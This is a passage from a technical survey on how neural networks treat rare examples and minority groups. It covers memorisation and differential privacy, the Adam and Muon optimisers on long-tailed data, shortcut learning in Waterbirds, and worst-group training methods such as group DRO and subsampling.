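MNIST digits vary little and each has thousands of examples, which probably explains why so few test images depend on a single training image. In CIFAR-100, removing every training image that belonged to a pair lowered overall accuracy from 76.1% to 73.5%. Accuracy on the 888 paired test images fell from 72.1% to 45.4%, which accounts for nearly all of the overall loss. The removed images therefore helped the model classify a few similar test images and had almost no effect on the rest.

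Some of the effect reflects how researchers collected the photographs. Pairs with an influence above 0.4 were almost always near-duplicates or pictures from the same series, which would be less common in the inputs to a deployed system. More than 80% of the influences were below that level, and in most of those pairs the images looked alike but came from different sources. The experiment gives good evidence that networks use individual rare examples, but it doesn't test Feldman's stronger claim that networks have to memorise the useless examples too. That claim still depends on the theorem.

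### Storing irrelevant details

A model may have to store much more than an example's label. Brown, Bun and colleagues (2021), in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, studied tasks in which each kind of case fixes some features and leaves the others random. In one task, an algorithm must identify which kind a string of zeros and ones belongs to. Two examples of the same kind would agree on all the fixed positions and about half of the random ones, so comparing them would rule out many irrelevant positions. With only one example, the algorithm can't tell which positions matter, so discarding any of them risks losing one that does.

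Brown and colleagues prove that every near-optimal algorithm for these tasks produces a model that encodes a fixed fraction of all the information in the training data, much of it irrelevant. In a task that imitates next-word prediction, the model has to encode almost everything about a large subset of the examples. The proofs assume that one kind of example provides no information about another. Brown and colleagues call this a significant simplification for language and images, but they expect weaker versions of the results to hold without it. The results concern what a model contains, and an attacker may not be able to extract all of it.

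### The unequal cost of privacy

When training data describe people, the examples that a model most needs to memorise may be the most sensitive ones, such as the only record of a patient with an unusual combination of conditions. Differential privacy is a formal limit on how much any one record can affect the result of training. For any two data sets D and D′ that differ in a single record, and any set M of possible trained models, it requires that

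P(training on D gives a model in M) ≤ e^ε × P(training on D′ gives a model in M) + δ

A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ is a very small allowance for exceptions. When ε is small, someone who inspects the model has little basis for deciding whether a particular record was in the data.

This guarantee limits memorisation directly. In a task with ten equally likely classes, Feldman shows that a private algorithm can give an unpredictable singleton its recorded label with probability at most e^ε/10 + δ. If ε is about 1.8, that is 60%. He calculated the effect on groups whose kinds follow Zipf's law:

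| Kinds in the group | Training examples | Lowest achievable error | Extra error from the privacy limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 50,000 | 1.8% | 1.5 points |
| 5,000 | 10,000 | 11.3% | 3.5 points |
| 25,000 | 50,000 | 10.7% | 3.1 points |

Under the same privacy guarantee, a group with a fifth as many examples as another loses more than twice as much accuracy. The same is true of a group with an equal number of examples but five times as many kinds of case. Both groups have more of their cases in the long tail. Feldman expects the same pattern from other limits on memorisation, including compression.

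Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) published early measurements of this loss of accuracy in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*. They used DP-SGD, the most common method of private training. At each step, DP-SGD computes a separate gradient for every example in a small random batch and clips, or shortens, any gradient that exceeds a fixed length. It then adds up the gradients, adds random noise and updates the model. Clipping limits each example's influence on the model, and the noise hides the influence that remains.

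In their main experiment, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov cut the number of handwritten 8s in MNIST from 5,851 to 500 and left the other digits at about 6,000 examples each.

| Training | Accuracy on 8 | Accuracy on 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Without privacy | 97% | 99% |
| With privacy (ε = 6.23) | 77% | 98% |

Clipping alone or noise alone reduced accuracy on 8s only to 93%, so most of the damage came from the combination. A batch of 256 images contained two or three 8s, and the model needed large corrections from these because it usually misclassified them. After 60 passes through the data with both clipping and noise, the average gradient on 8s still had a length of 110, compared with 11 for the common digits. Clipping cut each example's gradient to a length of at most 1. Noise of similar size then obscured the few gradients from 8s, and further training did not close the gap.

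The same study found that a gender classifier trained on 29,500 lighter-skinned and 500 darker-skinned faces had larger losses in accuracy on the darker-skinned faces, and that a classifier of positive and negative tweets had larger losses on tweets in African-American English. Group size did not fully explain the losses. In a task of sorting photographs of plants and animals, the private model did well on reptiles even though they were relatively scarce. The networks were small by current standards, with at most 27 million parameters.

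Feldman's bound can't explain the lost accuracy on 8s. At ε = 6.23, it limits a probability to e^ε/10, or about 51, which has no effect because probabilities never exceed 1. The 8s were also a group of 500 examples rather than a single one, and *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping* (2025) notes that the privacy guarantee for a group weakens exponentially with the group's size, so it is too weak to explain such losses. Much of the lost accuracy may therefore come from how DP-SGD achieves privacy, in which case better methods could reduce it.

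Better tuning may reduce the unequal loss of accuracy. *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (2025) cites earlier research which inferred that the inequality arises mainly when developers reuse settings chosen for models without privacy. But tuning did not remove the gap in the MNIST experiment. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tried several combinations of clipping and noise at each level of privacy, and the best private models were still at least 20 points less accurate on 8s than on 2s. Larger batches narrowed the gap but weakened the privacy guarantee.

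Adaptive clipping adjusts the maximum gradient length during training. If this limit falls too low, it suppresses the large gradients of minority groups. In 2025 experiments, bounded adaptive clipping, which sets a minimum for the limit, improved accuracy on the worst-performing class. No other method tested beat it on both overall performance and equality between groups.

Recent theory also attributes the cost to clipping and noise. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data*, prove that private training of a simplified two-layer network produces a much larger error on atypical examples than on the data as a whole. Clipping shrinks the updates through which the network would memorise an example's details, and noise disrupts what it has stored. They report that experiments on MNIST and on CIFAR-10,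 a set of small photographs in ten classes, agree with the theory. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) traces unequal losses to the shortage of examples, heavier clipping of groups with larger gradients, and differences in the strength of each group's useful features. A group with weak features can therefore lose accuracy even if it is not small.

Ideally, private training would suppress labelling mistakes and keep the unusual but valid examples. Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, criticise existing methods for treating the two alike, so that suppressing noise also discards cases that matter for fairness. Feldman's argument suggests that the two are hard to separate because, when an example is the only one of its kind, the rest of the training set may not show whether its label is a mistake. A person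 looking at the photograph can often tell, but only by using knowledge from outside the data. Feldman also mentions setting a different level of privacy for each group, which could even out the loss of accuracy but would give the smaller group weaker protection.

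## Why training learns frequent patterns and shortcuts first

A model with enough capacity to memorise every rare example still needs enough training steps to do it. Training on the average loss fits common patterns first, and developers stop when the computing budget runs out or the average stops improving. The model may therefore never properly fit the patterns that training reaches late.

### One step of gradient descent

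Each step of gradient descent moves the parameters a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss. Since the gradient splits by group, a single step is

new w = w − α(p₁∇R₁ + p₂∇R₂ + … + pₖ∇Rₖ)

where w stands for the parameters, α is the step size, p₁ is group 1's share of the data and ∇R₁ is the gradient of its error.

*Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) uses a simple case to show the effect of the weighting. Each group has its own parameter, and its loss is half the squared distance between that parameter and its best value. Every step then multiplies the distance by 1 − αp. With a step size of 1, the number of steps needed to remove 99% of the distance is as follows.

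| Group's share of the data | Steps needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 7 |
| 10% | 44 |
| 0.1% | about 4,600 |

A larger step size can speed up learning for the rarest group by less than a factor of four. With a step size above 4, the parameter of the group with half the data would overshoot its best value and end up further from it after every step.

Real groups share parameters, so a rare group can benefit from what the model learns from a common one. The slowdown for rare classes also depends on how similar the examples within a class are. A thousand similar examples push the parameters in the same direction, so their effects add up. When Kunstner and colleagues generated inputs that were nearly at right angles to one another, gradient descent learned each example more or less separately, and the rare classes no longer lagged.

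### Adam and rare words

An optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into changes in the parameters. Adam, long the default for language models, divides each parameter's update by a running average of the size of its recent gradients. Without averaging over earlier steps, Adam would use only the sign of each gradient. A group's share of the data changes the size of its gradient but not the sign, so in the simple case above, the parameters for rare and common groups would then change at the same speed.

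Kunstner and colleagues compared Adam with plain gradient descent by training GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model, on Wikipedia articles. They sorted the model's roughly 50,000 tokens by frequency into ten groups, each covering about a tenth of the text. Adam reduced the loss in all ten groups. Plain gradient descent made little or no progress on the rare tokens, and after 15,000 steps its loss on the rarest tenth of the text was still higher than at the start. The same difference appeared on text held out of training. Because rare words together make up much of any text, slow progress on them also slowed the improvement in average loss.

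To check whether imbalance was the cause, they added about 10,000 rare classes to the MNIST digits by copying images and stamping a barcode in the corner. Each new class had five images, while the ten original classes had about 5,000 each. Plain gradient descent made almost no progress on the barcoded half of the data, but Adam made progress on both halves. The barcodes were not inherently hard to learn, because both optimisers reached negligible error within 200 steps when trained on the barcoded images alone, which were balanced. The two optimisers also performed about equally on photographs from a balanced subset of ImageNet, but a gap opened when class sizes followed Zipf's law.

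The gap also appeared when every step used the whole data set, so it was not caused by small random batches leaving out rare classes. Giving rare classes more weight helped plain gradient descent. Weighting each class by 1/p, where p is its share of the data, fully cancels the imbalance but failed on some problems. A milder weight of 1/√p worked more consistently.

Kunstner and colleagues don't claim that imbalance is the only reason for Adam's advantage, and they show that plain gradient descent eventually fits every class on a small problem. For an idealised case in which each class has one distinct input, they prove that the loss on a class after t steps is proportional to 1/(pt), where p is the class's share of the training data. A class a thousandth as common therefore needs a thousand times as many steps to reach the same loss. On a large model, that can be more steps than it is practical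 to run.

### Muon and rare facts

Muon, an optimiser that Keller Jordan and co-workers introduced in 2024, goes further than Adam in evening out the updates. The parameters of a network layer form a matrix, and so does their gradient. Any matrix is a sum of simple patterns, each of which links one direction in the layer's input to one direction in its output:

gradient = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The numbers s₁, s₂ and so on are the pattern strengths. Muon sets them all to about 1, so weak patterns change as much as strong ones. If a common fact and a rare fact correspond to different patterns, both get updates of about the same size. Adam instead evens out the updates to individual matrix entries, and whether that also evens out the updates to facts depends on how the network encodes them.

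Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, tested the idea on invented biographies. They trained a model with 160 million parameters to answer questions about 32,768 people, such as where each was born or worked. The most frequent person had 196,608 training examples, and each of the 16,384 least frequent had six. The table shows how often the first token of the model's answer was correct after 10,000 training steps.

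| Training examples per person | Muon | Adam | Gradient descent with momentum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 100% | 100% | 42.2% |
| 24 | 100% | 89.0% | 29.4% |
| 6 | 97.6% | 26.4% | 12.6% |

Momentum means that each update also includes a fading sum of earlier gradients. Adam probably scores lower partly because it learns more slowly. On people with 24 examples, it scored only 29.8% after 5,000 steps, then tripled its score over the next 5,000. Muon was also slow on people with six examples, scoring only 32.0% at the halfway point. The test measures recall of facts in the training data, so it doesn't show that Muon helps with new cases.

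The researchers then used Muon for some matrices and Adam for the others. Using Muon only for the matrices that earlier research had identified as the main store of facts gave 95.4% on the rarest people. Using it only for the matrices that determine which tokens the model attends to gave 28.6%, barely better than Adam alone. This supports the proposed mechanism. The gain on rare facts doesn't seem to make average performance worse. On ordinary web text, a model of the same size had a loss of 3.57 with Muon and 3.92 with Adam after 10,000 steps.

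Image classifiers show a similar but more temporary benefit. In *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization*, Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2025) trained networks on small photographs, with 20 times as many images in the common classes as in the rare ones. Muon matched two simpler optimisers on the common classes and beat them on the rare ones, especially early in training. One of the two, Signum, resembles Adam because it uses only the signs of averaged gradients. For a linear model, Vasudeva and colleagues prove that plain gradient descent and a simplified Muon end at the same solution, so Muon's only advantage there is that it learns the rare classes sooner. *Why Muon Outperforms Adam* (2026) also links Muon's advantage to imbalance. In models with 9 million parameters, more imbalanced training data widened the gap between Muon and Adam in a measure of how sharply the loss curves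 along each update.

The even updates may make a network perform worse on unfamiliar combinations of inputs. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) trained a small network on a simple task with seven input formats and seven output formats, using only 14 of the 49 pairings. With plain gradient descent, the network learned a shared rule that also worked on the other pairings. With a simplified Muon, it fitted the training pairings perfectly but failed on most of the others, apparently because it had memorised each pairing separately. This is a toy problem, but the choice of optimiser matters in practice, since DeepSeek trained its V4 model with Muon, according to Dragutinović and colleagues.

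Jacobs and Burkholz (2026) argue in *From Parallel to Sequential* that the noise in real training restores some of the usual order, in which stronger patterns are learned first. A gradient from a small batch of examples is the true gradient plus noise. When the noise is much larger than the gradient, the sum is almost equally likely to be positive or negative, with a slight bias towards the true sign. If the true gradient is a tenth of the noise's standard deviation, the average sign is about 0.08, and if it is a hundredth, about 0.008. Without noise, both would be 1. Averaged over many steps, the update is therefore roughly proportional to the true gradient again, so stronger patterns are learned faster. They derive this for simplified linear networks, and find that smaller batches also lead to simpler internal representations in vision and language models.

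If the same effect applies to rare facts, Muon's advantage on them should shrink as batches get smaller. But noise doesn't always restore the benefits of learning in sequence. Dragutinović and colleagues' network failed on new pairings despite the noise from training in batches.

### How a background becomes a shortcut

The same arithmetic explains how a shortcut can take hold in Waterbirds, whose 4,795 training images fall into four groups.

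| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

Bird and background agree in 4,555 images, or 95%. Suppose a model starts by giving each label a probability of 0.5. The usual loss for classification is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the right label, so the average loss starts at 0.69. Each image pushes the model's output toward the right label with a strength equal to the probability given to the wrong label, which is 0.5 for every image at the start.

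All 4,795 images pull the model towards using the shape and plumage of the bird. The 4,555 matching images also pull it towards using the background, while the other 240 pull against this, which leaves a net force 90% as large. If the background is a sufficiently stronger signal in the input, the model therefore picks it up faster. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) states the condition for a simple linear model. The shortcut dominates when

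shortcut's strength × (2a − 1) > genuine feature's strength

where a is the share of examples in which the shortcut agrees with the label. With a = 0.95, the shortcut has to be only about 11% stronger. In experiments on synthetic data, the model's behaviour on minority examples changed where the formula predicted.

Now suppose the model has learned only the background and gives a probability of 95% to the label that goes with it. The average loss has fallen to 0.20, so the background alone has removed 71% of the original loss. Each matching image now pulls with a force of only 0.05, and each of the 240 others with a force of 0.95. Each group's total is about 228, and the two totals pull in opposite directions on the model's use of the background, so the model stops relying on it more. Both groups still pull towards using the bird, but their combined force has dropped from about 2,400 to 456.

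Three-quarters of the remaining loss comes from the 240 mismatched images. The model can reduce that loss by learning to recognise birds or by memorising those images individually. Sagawa and colleagues' networks fitted almost every training image but were right on only 60% of new waterbirds on land. They had removed nearly all the remaining loss without learning to recognise those birds reliably.

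### Why networks neglect the bird

One explanation is simplicity bias, a tendency of training to find simple functions before complicated ones. In a two-layer linear network, the strength θ of each learned pattern grows according to

dθ/dt = θ(λ − θ)

where λ is its final strength, set by how strongly the pattern predicts the answer across the whole data set. Growth is slow while θ is small. If every pattern starts at 0.001, one with λ = 1 is half learned at time 6.9, when one with λ = 0.1 has reached only 2% of its final strength. The weaker pattern is half learned at time 46. In Vasudeva and colleagues' model of imbalanced classes, λ is proportional to a class's share of the data, so the same mechanism puts both frequent classes and prominent shortcuts first.

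In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) tested for simplicity bias by stacking a handwritten digit on top of a photograph of a car or truck. Either half was enough to determine the label, but the trained networks relied only on the digit, the simpler half. Shuffling the digits among the test images reduced accuracy to chance, while shuffling the photographs hardly affected it.

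But simplicity bias can also protect against a shortcut. Dragutinović and colleagues added one bright pixel to each MNIST digit, in a position that indicated the label. They then moved the pixel to the position for a different digit and checked whether the network followed the digit or the pixel. Networks trained with plain gradient descent mostly followed the digit, and those trained with Muon mostly followed the pixel. When they made the pixel brighter, the ranking reversed, and Muon gave better accuracy on digits without a pixel. Gradient descent first learns the stronger feature in the data, which need not be the shortcut. Muon largely lacks the bias towards learning one feature at a time, yet its networks still used the pixel, so simplicity bias can't be the only cause of shortcuts.

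Another explanation is gradient starvation, in which learning one feature removes the signal for others. The fall from 2,400 to 456 in the Waterbirds calculation is an example. In the two-layer linear network above, each pattern grows independently, so the network learns a weak pattern slowly whether or not a strong one is present. If starvation is the cause instead, the network should learn the neglected feature much more readily when the shortcut is missing.

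Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2021) made a comparison of this kind in *Gradient Starvation*. They trained a network to separate two interlocking crescents of points, and it learned the curved boundary between them. When they moved the crescents slightly apart, so that a straight line could separate them, the network learned a nearly straight boundary and ignored the curve. The network was able to learn the more complicated feature, but did not do so once a simpler one had removed most of the loss. (Badhe and colleagues use the term gradient starvation for something else, the way that frequent updates from common data overwrite the sparse ones from rare facts.)

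Alternatively, the network may learn the bird's features but give the background too much weight in its final layer. The earlier layers turn an image into a list of features, and the final layer combines them into a prediction. Shuffling half of an image shows which features the prediction depends on, but the earlier layers can also contain features that have little effect on the prediction.

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) looked for such unused features. They trained networks normally on Waterbirds, froze all but the final layer, and refitted that layer on a small set of images with equal numbers from each group. Worst-group accuracy rose from about 75% to about 93%, so the frozen layers must already have contained most of the information needed to tell the birds apart. This is strong evidence that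 the network neglected the bird largely because of how the final layer weighted its features. Retraining that layer is therefore a possible remedy.

Simplicity bias or gradient starvation could still explain why the final layer relied on the background. The networks also may not have learned about birds from Waterbirds, because, like Sagawa and colleagues' networks, they had already been trained on ImageNet, which includes dozens of kinds of bird. A network that starts from random parameters has no such features, and it may never develop them if a shortcut removes most of the loss early in training.

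## Training for the worst-off group and what it costs

Developers can raise accuracy on the group where a model does worst by retraining the final layer, changing how much each group counts in the loss, discarding data from the larger groups, or minimising the largest group error instead of the average error. These methods differ in how many examples need group labels and how much accuracy the other groups lose.

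### Changing the weights

Reweighting multiplies the loss on each example by 1/(kp), where k is the number of groups and p is the share of the example's own group. The shares then cancel out of the group sum, which leaves the plain average of the group errors:

reweighted loss = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₖ) / k

Resampling has the same aim but draws examples from every group equally often instead of changing the loss. Both methods need a group label for every training example. Developers who have only class labels can balance the classes instead.

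In the Waterbirds dataset, reweighting makes each waterbird on land count as much as 62 landbirds on land, so images in which the bird and background don't match carry half of the total weight. At the start of training, this removes the net pull towards using the background, which without reweighting is 90% as strong as the pull towards using the bird.

This effect can wear off. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs, weighting one class over the other by up to 256 to 1 in either direction. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images a network labelled as dogs, but after 1,000 passes through the data they had no clear effect. On average, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on an image's label, compared with 78% of models that differed only in their random starting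 parameters. Each weighted prediction was a majority vote of nine networks, which makes agreement somewhat easier. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated the experiments on toy data and small photographs and also found that the effect faded.

The weights fade because, as noted earlier, a large network can fit every training example whatever its weight. With squared error, a fitted example has a loss of zero, and 62 times zero is still zero. The usual loss for classification never quite reaches zero, but the weights fade there too. Suppose an example lies a distance m on the right side of the boundary, and s is the overall scale of the model's outputs. Once the model fits the example well, its loss is close to e^(−sm). Multiplying that by a weight w gives

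w × e^(−sm) = e^(−s(m − (ln w)/s))

A weight of w therefore has the same effect as moving the example closer to the boundary by (ln w)/s. After a network has fitted all its examples, further training lowers the loss mainly by increasing s, which shrinks this shift. For a weight of 62, the shift is 0.41 when s is 10 and 0.04 when s is 100. As s grows without bound, a linear model's boundary comes to depend only on where the nearest examples lie. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) analyzes this process formally.

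The same formula shows why some forms of regularisation restore the effect. An L2 penalty adds a multiple of the squared parameters to the loss, which stops s from growing without limit. Byrd and Lipton found that it preserved some of the influence of the weights. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, doesn't limit the size of the parameters and had no such effect. Early stopping ends training while s is still small. Many developers stop early anyway. They usually fine-tune BERT, a 2018 language model, for three or four passes through the data, whereas Byrd and Lipton's most heavily weighted BERT models took more than 100 passes to settle.

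### Discarding data

Subsampling discards examples at random from the larger groups until every group is the same size as the smallest. This leaves 224 of the 4,795 images in Waterbirds and 5,548 of the 162,770 in CelebA. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) found that subsampling still did about as well as resampling on both data sets. Its worst-group accuracy was 89.1% on Waterbirds and 85.6% on CelebA, compared with 87.6% and 84.3% for resampling. Training was also several times faster.

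Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues explain this with the statistics of extreme values in *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022). They study linear classifiers whose boundary lies halfway between the nearest examples of the two classes. Suppose a single measurement follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in both classes, centred at −4 for one and at 4 for the other. The error rate of the worse-served class is lowest when the boundary is at 0. If the training set has 10,000 examples of the class centred at −4 and 100 of the class centred at 4, the larger class has more chances to produce an extreme value.

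| | Typical nearest example, larger class | Typical nearest example, smaller class | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the data | −0.15 | 1.49 | 0.67 |
| 100 examples of each class | −1.49 | 1.49 | 0 |

When the model is trained on all the data, the boundary moves towards the smaller class, and that class's error is about 14 times what it would be with a boundary at 0. Discarding examples removes most of the extreme examples and on average moves the boundary back. Reweighting can't do this in a model that fits every example, because the extreme examples remain whatever their weight. If the measurements are spread evenly between fixed limits, both classes have examples close to their limits, and Chaudhuri and colleagues prove that discarding data makes no difference. They prove similar results for unequal groups within balanced classes.

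Resampling with early stopping resembles subsampling because, as Idrissi and colleagues point out, training that draws equally from every group soon covers all the rare examples but takes much longer to cover all the common ones. Their best resampled model on Waterbirds stopped training after three passes. By then it would have drawn each waterbird on land about 64 times, but would not have drawn more than a third of the landbirds on land at all.

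Subsampling fails when it discards information that the model needs. In MultiNLI, it leaves 9,126 of 206,175 sentence pairs, and Idrissi and colleagues measured a worst-group accuracy of 68.9%, about nine points below the best method. They suggest that the shortcut in MultiNLI is mild, since only about 7% of the pairs contain a negation, so removing it improves accuracy less than losing the data reduces it.

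### Minimising the largest group error

Fixed weights don't guarantee equal results, because some groups are harder to fit than others. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) instead minimises

max(R₁, R₂, …, Rₖ)

Sagawa and colleagues developed a practical version for neural networks. The algorithm gives each group a weight q. As training proceeds, it multiplies q by e^(ηR), where R is the group's current error and η is a small constant, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. Groups with large errors therefore gain weight until the model improves on them. The method adds less than 5% to the training time but requires a group label for every training example.

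No mixture of the groups can have a higher average loss than the worst group alone. Minimising the largest group loss therefore protects against any change in the groups' shares, as long as the cases within each group stay similar. When groups need different answers, this protection can make the average loss much higher. In the earlier example with one number for two groups, group DRO gives the answer 0.5, which makes the two groups' losses equal but nearly triples the average loss.

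Group DRO can also lose its effect in a model that fits every example. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, prove this for squared error in linear models with more parameters than examples. Each gradient step adds a multiple of each training input to the parameters. If the inputs are linearly independent, only one set of parameters reachable in this way fits all the examples, so a model that fits them all ends up with those parameters however the examples are weighted. Zhai and colleagues extend the result to very wide networks, and to any scheme whose example weights settle at positive values. In a demonstration with five images of a 0 and one of a 1, ordinary training, reweighting and group DRO all ended with the same parameters.

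The worst-group test accuracies that Sagawa and colleagues measured show how much depends on regularisation.

| Training conditions | Waterbirds, average loss | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, average loss | CelebA, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard settings | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong L2 penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

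Regularisation made ordinary training worse for the smallest groups. A network that can't fit all its training data has to make some mistakes, and mistakes in a small group add least to the average loss. With the strong penalty, the ordinary Waterbirds model classified only 35.7% of the worst group's training images correctly. Regularisation therefore brings back the trade-off between groups, and group DRO changes where the errors fall. This is consistent with another theorem by Zhai and colleagues, that a penalty too weak to lower training performance substantially leaves the final model close to the ordinary one.

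Accuracy also drops more from training to test for small groups. In the Waterbirds model with a strong penalty, the drop was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues allowed for this by adding C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the number of examples in the group and C is a constant the developer chooses. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

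### Tilted loss

Li, Beirami and colleagues (2020), in *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization*, studied a family of objectives that range from the average to the maximum. Its group version is

tilted loss = (1/t) × ln(p₁e^(tR₁) + p₂e^(tR₂) + … + pₖe^(tRₖ))

As t approaches zero, this becomes the average loss, and as t grows, it approaches the largest group error. The following results apply it to two groups, with shares of 90% and 10%, using one number for each group.

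| t | Answer | Error on A | Error on B | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| No limit | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Raising t from 0 to 1 reduces B's error by 0.13 and increases the average error by less than 0.01. Li and colleagues prove that, for a class of simple models that includes linear and logistic regression, raising t never increases the largest loss or reduces the average loss.

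The formula also works on individual examples, without group labels. It weights each example's gradient in proportion to e^(t × its loss). But an example can have a large loss because it is rare or because its label is wrong, and a positive t gives more weight to both kinds, while a negative t gives both less. On CIFAR-10 photographs with 40% label noise, setting t to −2 raised accuracy from 71.9% to 76.8%. Li and colleagues also combine a positive t between groups with a negative t within each group, so that training emphasises a weak group but not its mislabelled members. This version needs group labels. Tilting still has the fading effect, since all the weights become equal once every example has a loss of zero.

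### Retraining only the final layer

Kirichenko and colleagues refit the final layer on a small balanced set drawn from the validation data, the examples that developers hold out of training to choose settings and decide when to stop. They repeat the fit on ten random balanced subsets and average the resulting parameters. The method requires group labels only for the validation data, and fitting one layer takes little compute.

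The method works only if the earlier layers keep the features that the weak group needs. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on a version of Waterbirds in which every background matched its bird. Worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images but 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, so the network still had the features to recognise the birds. The method did less well on the stacked images of digits and vehicles described earlier. When the digit always predicted the label, the frozen layers no longer held enough information about the vehicle.

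Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) note in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* that networks sometimes discard important features before the final layer. They therefore fit the new classifier to features selected from every layer, which improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

### Gains and costs

The table gives test accuracy from the original papers. The two rows for average loss differ because the studies used different settings.

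| Method | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 97.0% | 63.7% | 94.9% | 47.8% | Sagawa and colleagues |
| Resampling | 95.1% | 88.0% | 92.9% | 83.3% | Sagawa and colleagues |
| Group DRO | 93.5% | 91.4% | 92.9% | 88.9% | Sagawa and colleagues |
| Subsampling | not given | 89.1% | not given | 85.6% | Idrissi and colleagues |
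| Average loss | 98.1% | 74.9% | 95.3% | 46.9% | Kirichenko and colleagues |
| Final-layer retraining | 94.2% | 92.9% | 91.3% | 88.3% | Kirichenko and colleagues |

The methods raise worst-group accuracy by 18 to 41 percentage points and lower average accuracy by 2 to 4, but the loss applies to many more cases than the gain. Of 10,000 CelebA photographs, about 85 would show blond men. Group DRO would make at least 35 fewer mistakes on those photographs but 200 more overall, which means at least 235 more on everyone else.

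Some of group DRO's gain comes from comparing it with a weak baseline. Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 combinations of settings for each method and kept the one with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data. Ordinary training then reached 85.5% on the worst group in Waterbirds and 79.7% in CelebA, while group DRO reached 87.1% and 86.9%. The 1.6-point difference on Waterbirds was smaller than the variation between group DRO's runs.

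### Working without group labels

Several methods are designed to find the weak group automatically. Just Train Twice, which Liu and co-workers introduced in 2021, first trains a model briefly, on the assumption that the model will learn the shortcut and misclassify the examples that contradict it. It then trains a second model on a data set that repeats the misclassified examples many times. In the comparison by Kirichenko and colleagues, Just Train Twice reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.7% on Waterbirds and 81.1% on CelebA, but its average accuracy on CelebA was 88.0%, about seven points below ordinary training.

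The developer still has to decide how long to train the first model and how many times to repeat the examples it gets wrong. Researchers usually make these choices with a validation set that has group labels. To measure how much those labels matter, Idrissi and colleagues chose the settings by average validation accuracy instead. They also tested each method with only weak regularisation. The figures are worst-group accuracies, averaged over Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled as toxic or not.

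| Method | Group labels in training | Best settings | Settings chosen by average accuracy | Weak regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | no | 73.5% | 57.9% | 64.1% |
| Just Train Twice | no | 74.1% | 54.4% | 64.2% |
| Resampling by class | no | 76.2% | 63.1% | 69.7% |
| Resampling by group | yes | 78.4% | 61.2% | 66.4% |
| Subsampling by group | yes | 78.8% | 68.4% | 77.3% |
| Group DRO | yes | 80.5% | 65.6% | 70.2% |

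Every method scored at least ten points lower without group labels in the validation set. That drop is larger than the gap between the best and worst methods in the table when each has its best settings, so a developer with a small labelling budget should label the validation set first. Subsampling was the only method that hardly depended on regularisation, as expected from how it changes where the nearest examples lie.

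Methods still commonly depend on group labels in the validation data. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) states that all the methods it compares use group information to select the final model, including those designed to train without it. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) proposes a method that uses no group labels for training or model selection, and reports higher worst-group accuracy than Just Train Twice. Even with such a method, developers need labelled examples of a particular group to check that the model works for it.

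### Recent tests and pretrained models

The older results don't rank methods reliably. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) compared the worst-group accuracies that Yang and colleagues had reported for many methods on different data sets. Results on Waterbirds were only mildly correlated with results on CelebA and negatively correlated with results on NICO++. The best method on Waterbirds was the second-worst on NICO++. A developer therefore can't choose a method for a new problem by its Waterbirds score alone.

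Ordinary training still leaves large gaps on many of these tests. *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (2025) reports that the worst-group accuracy of ordinary training over nine data sets ranged from 35.0% on NICO++ to 82.1% on MetaShift, another collection of photographs.

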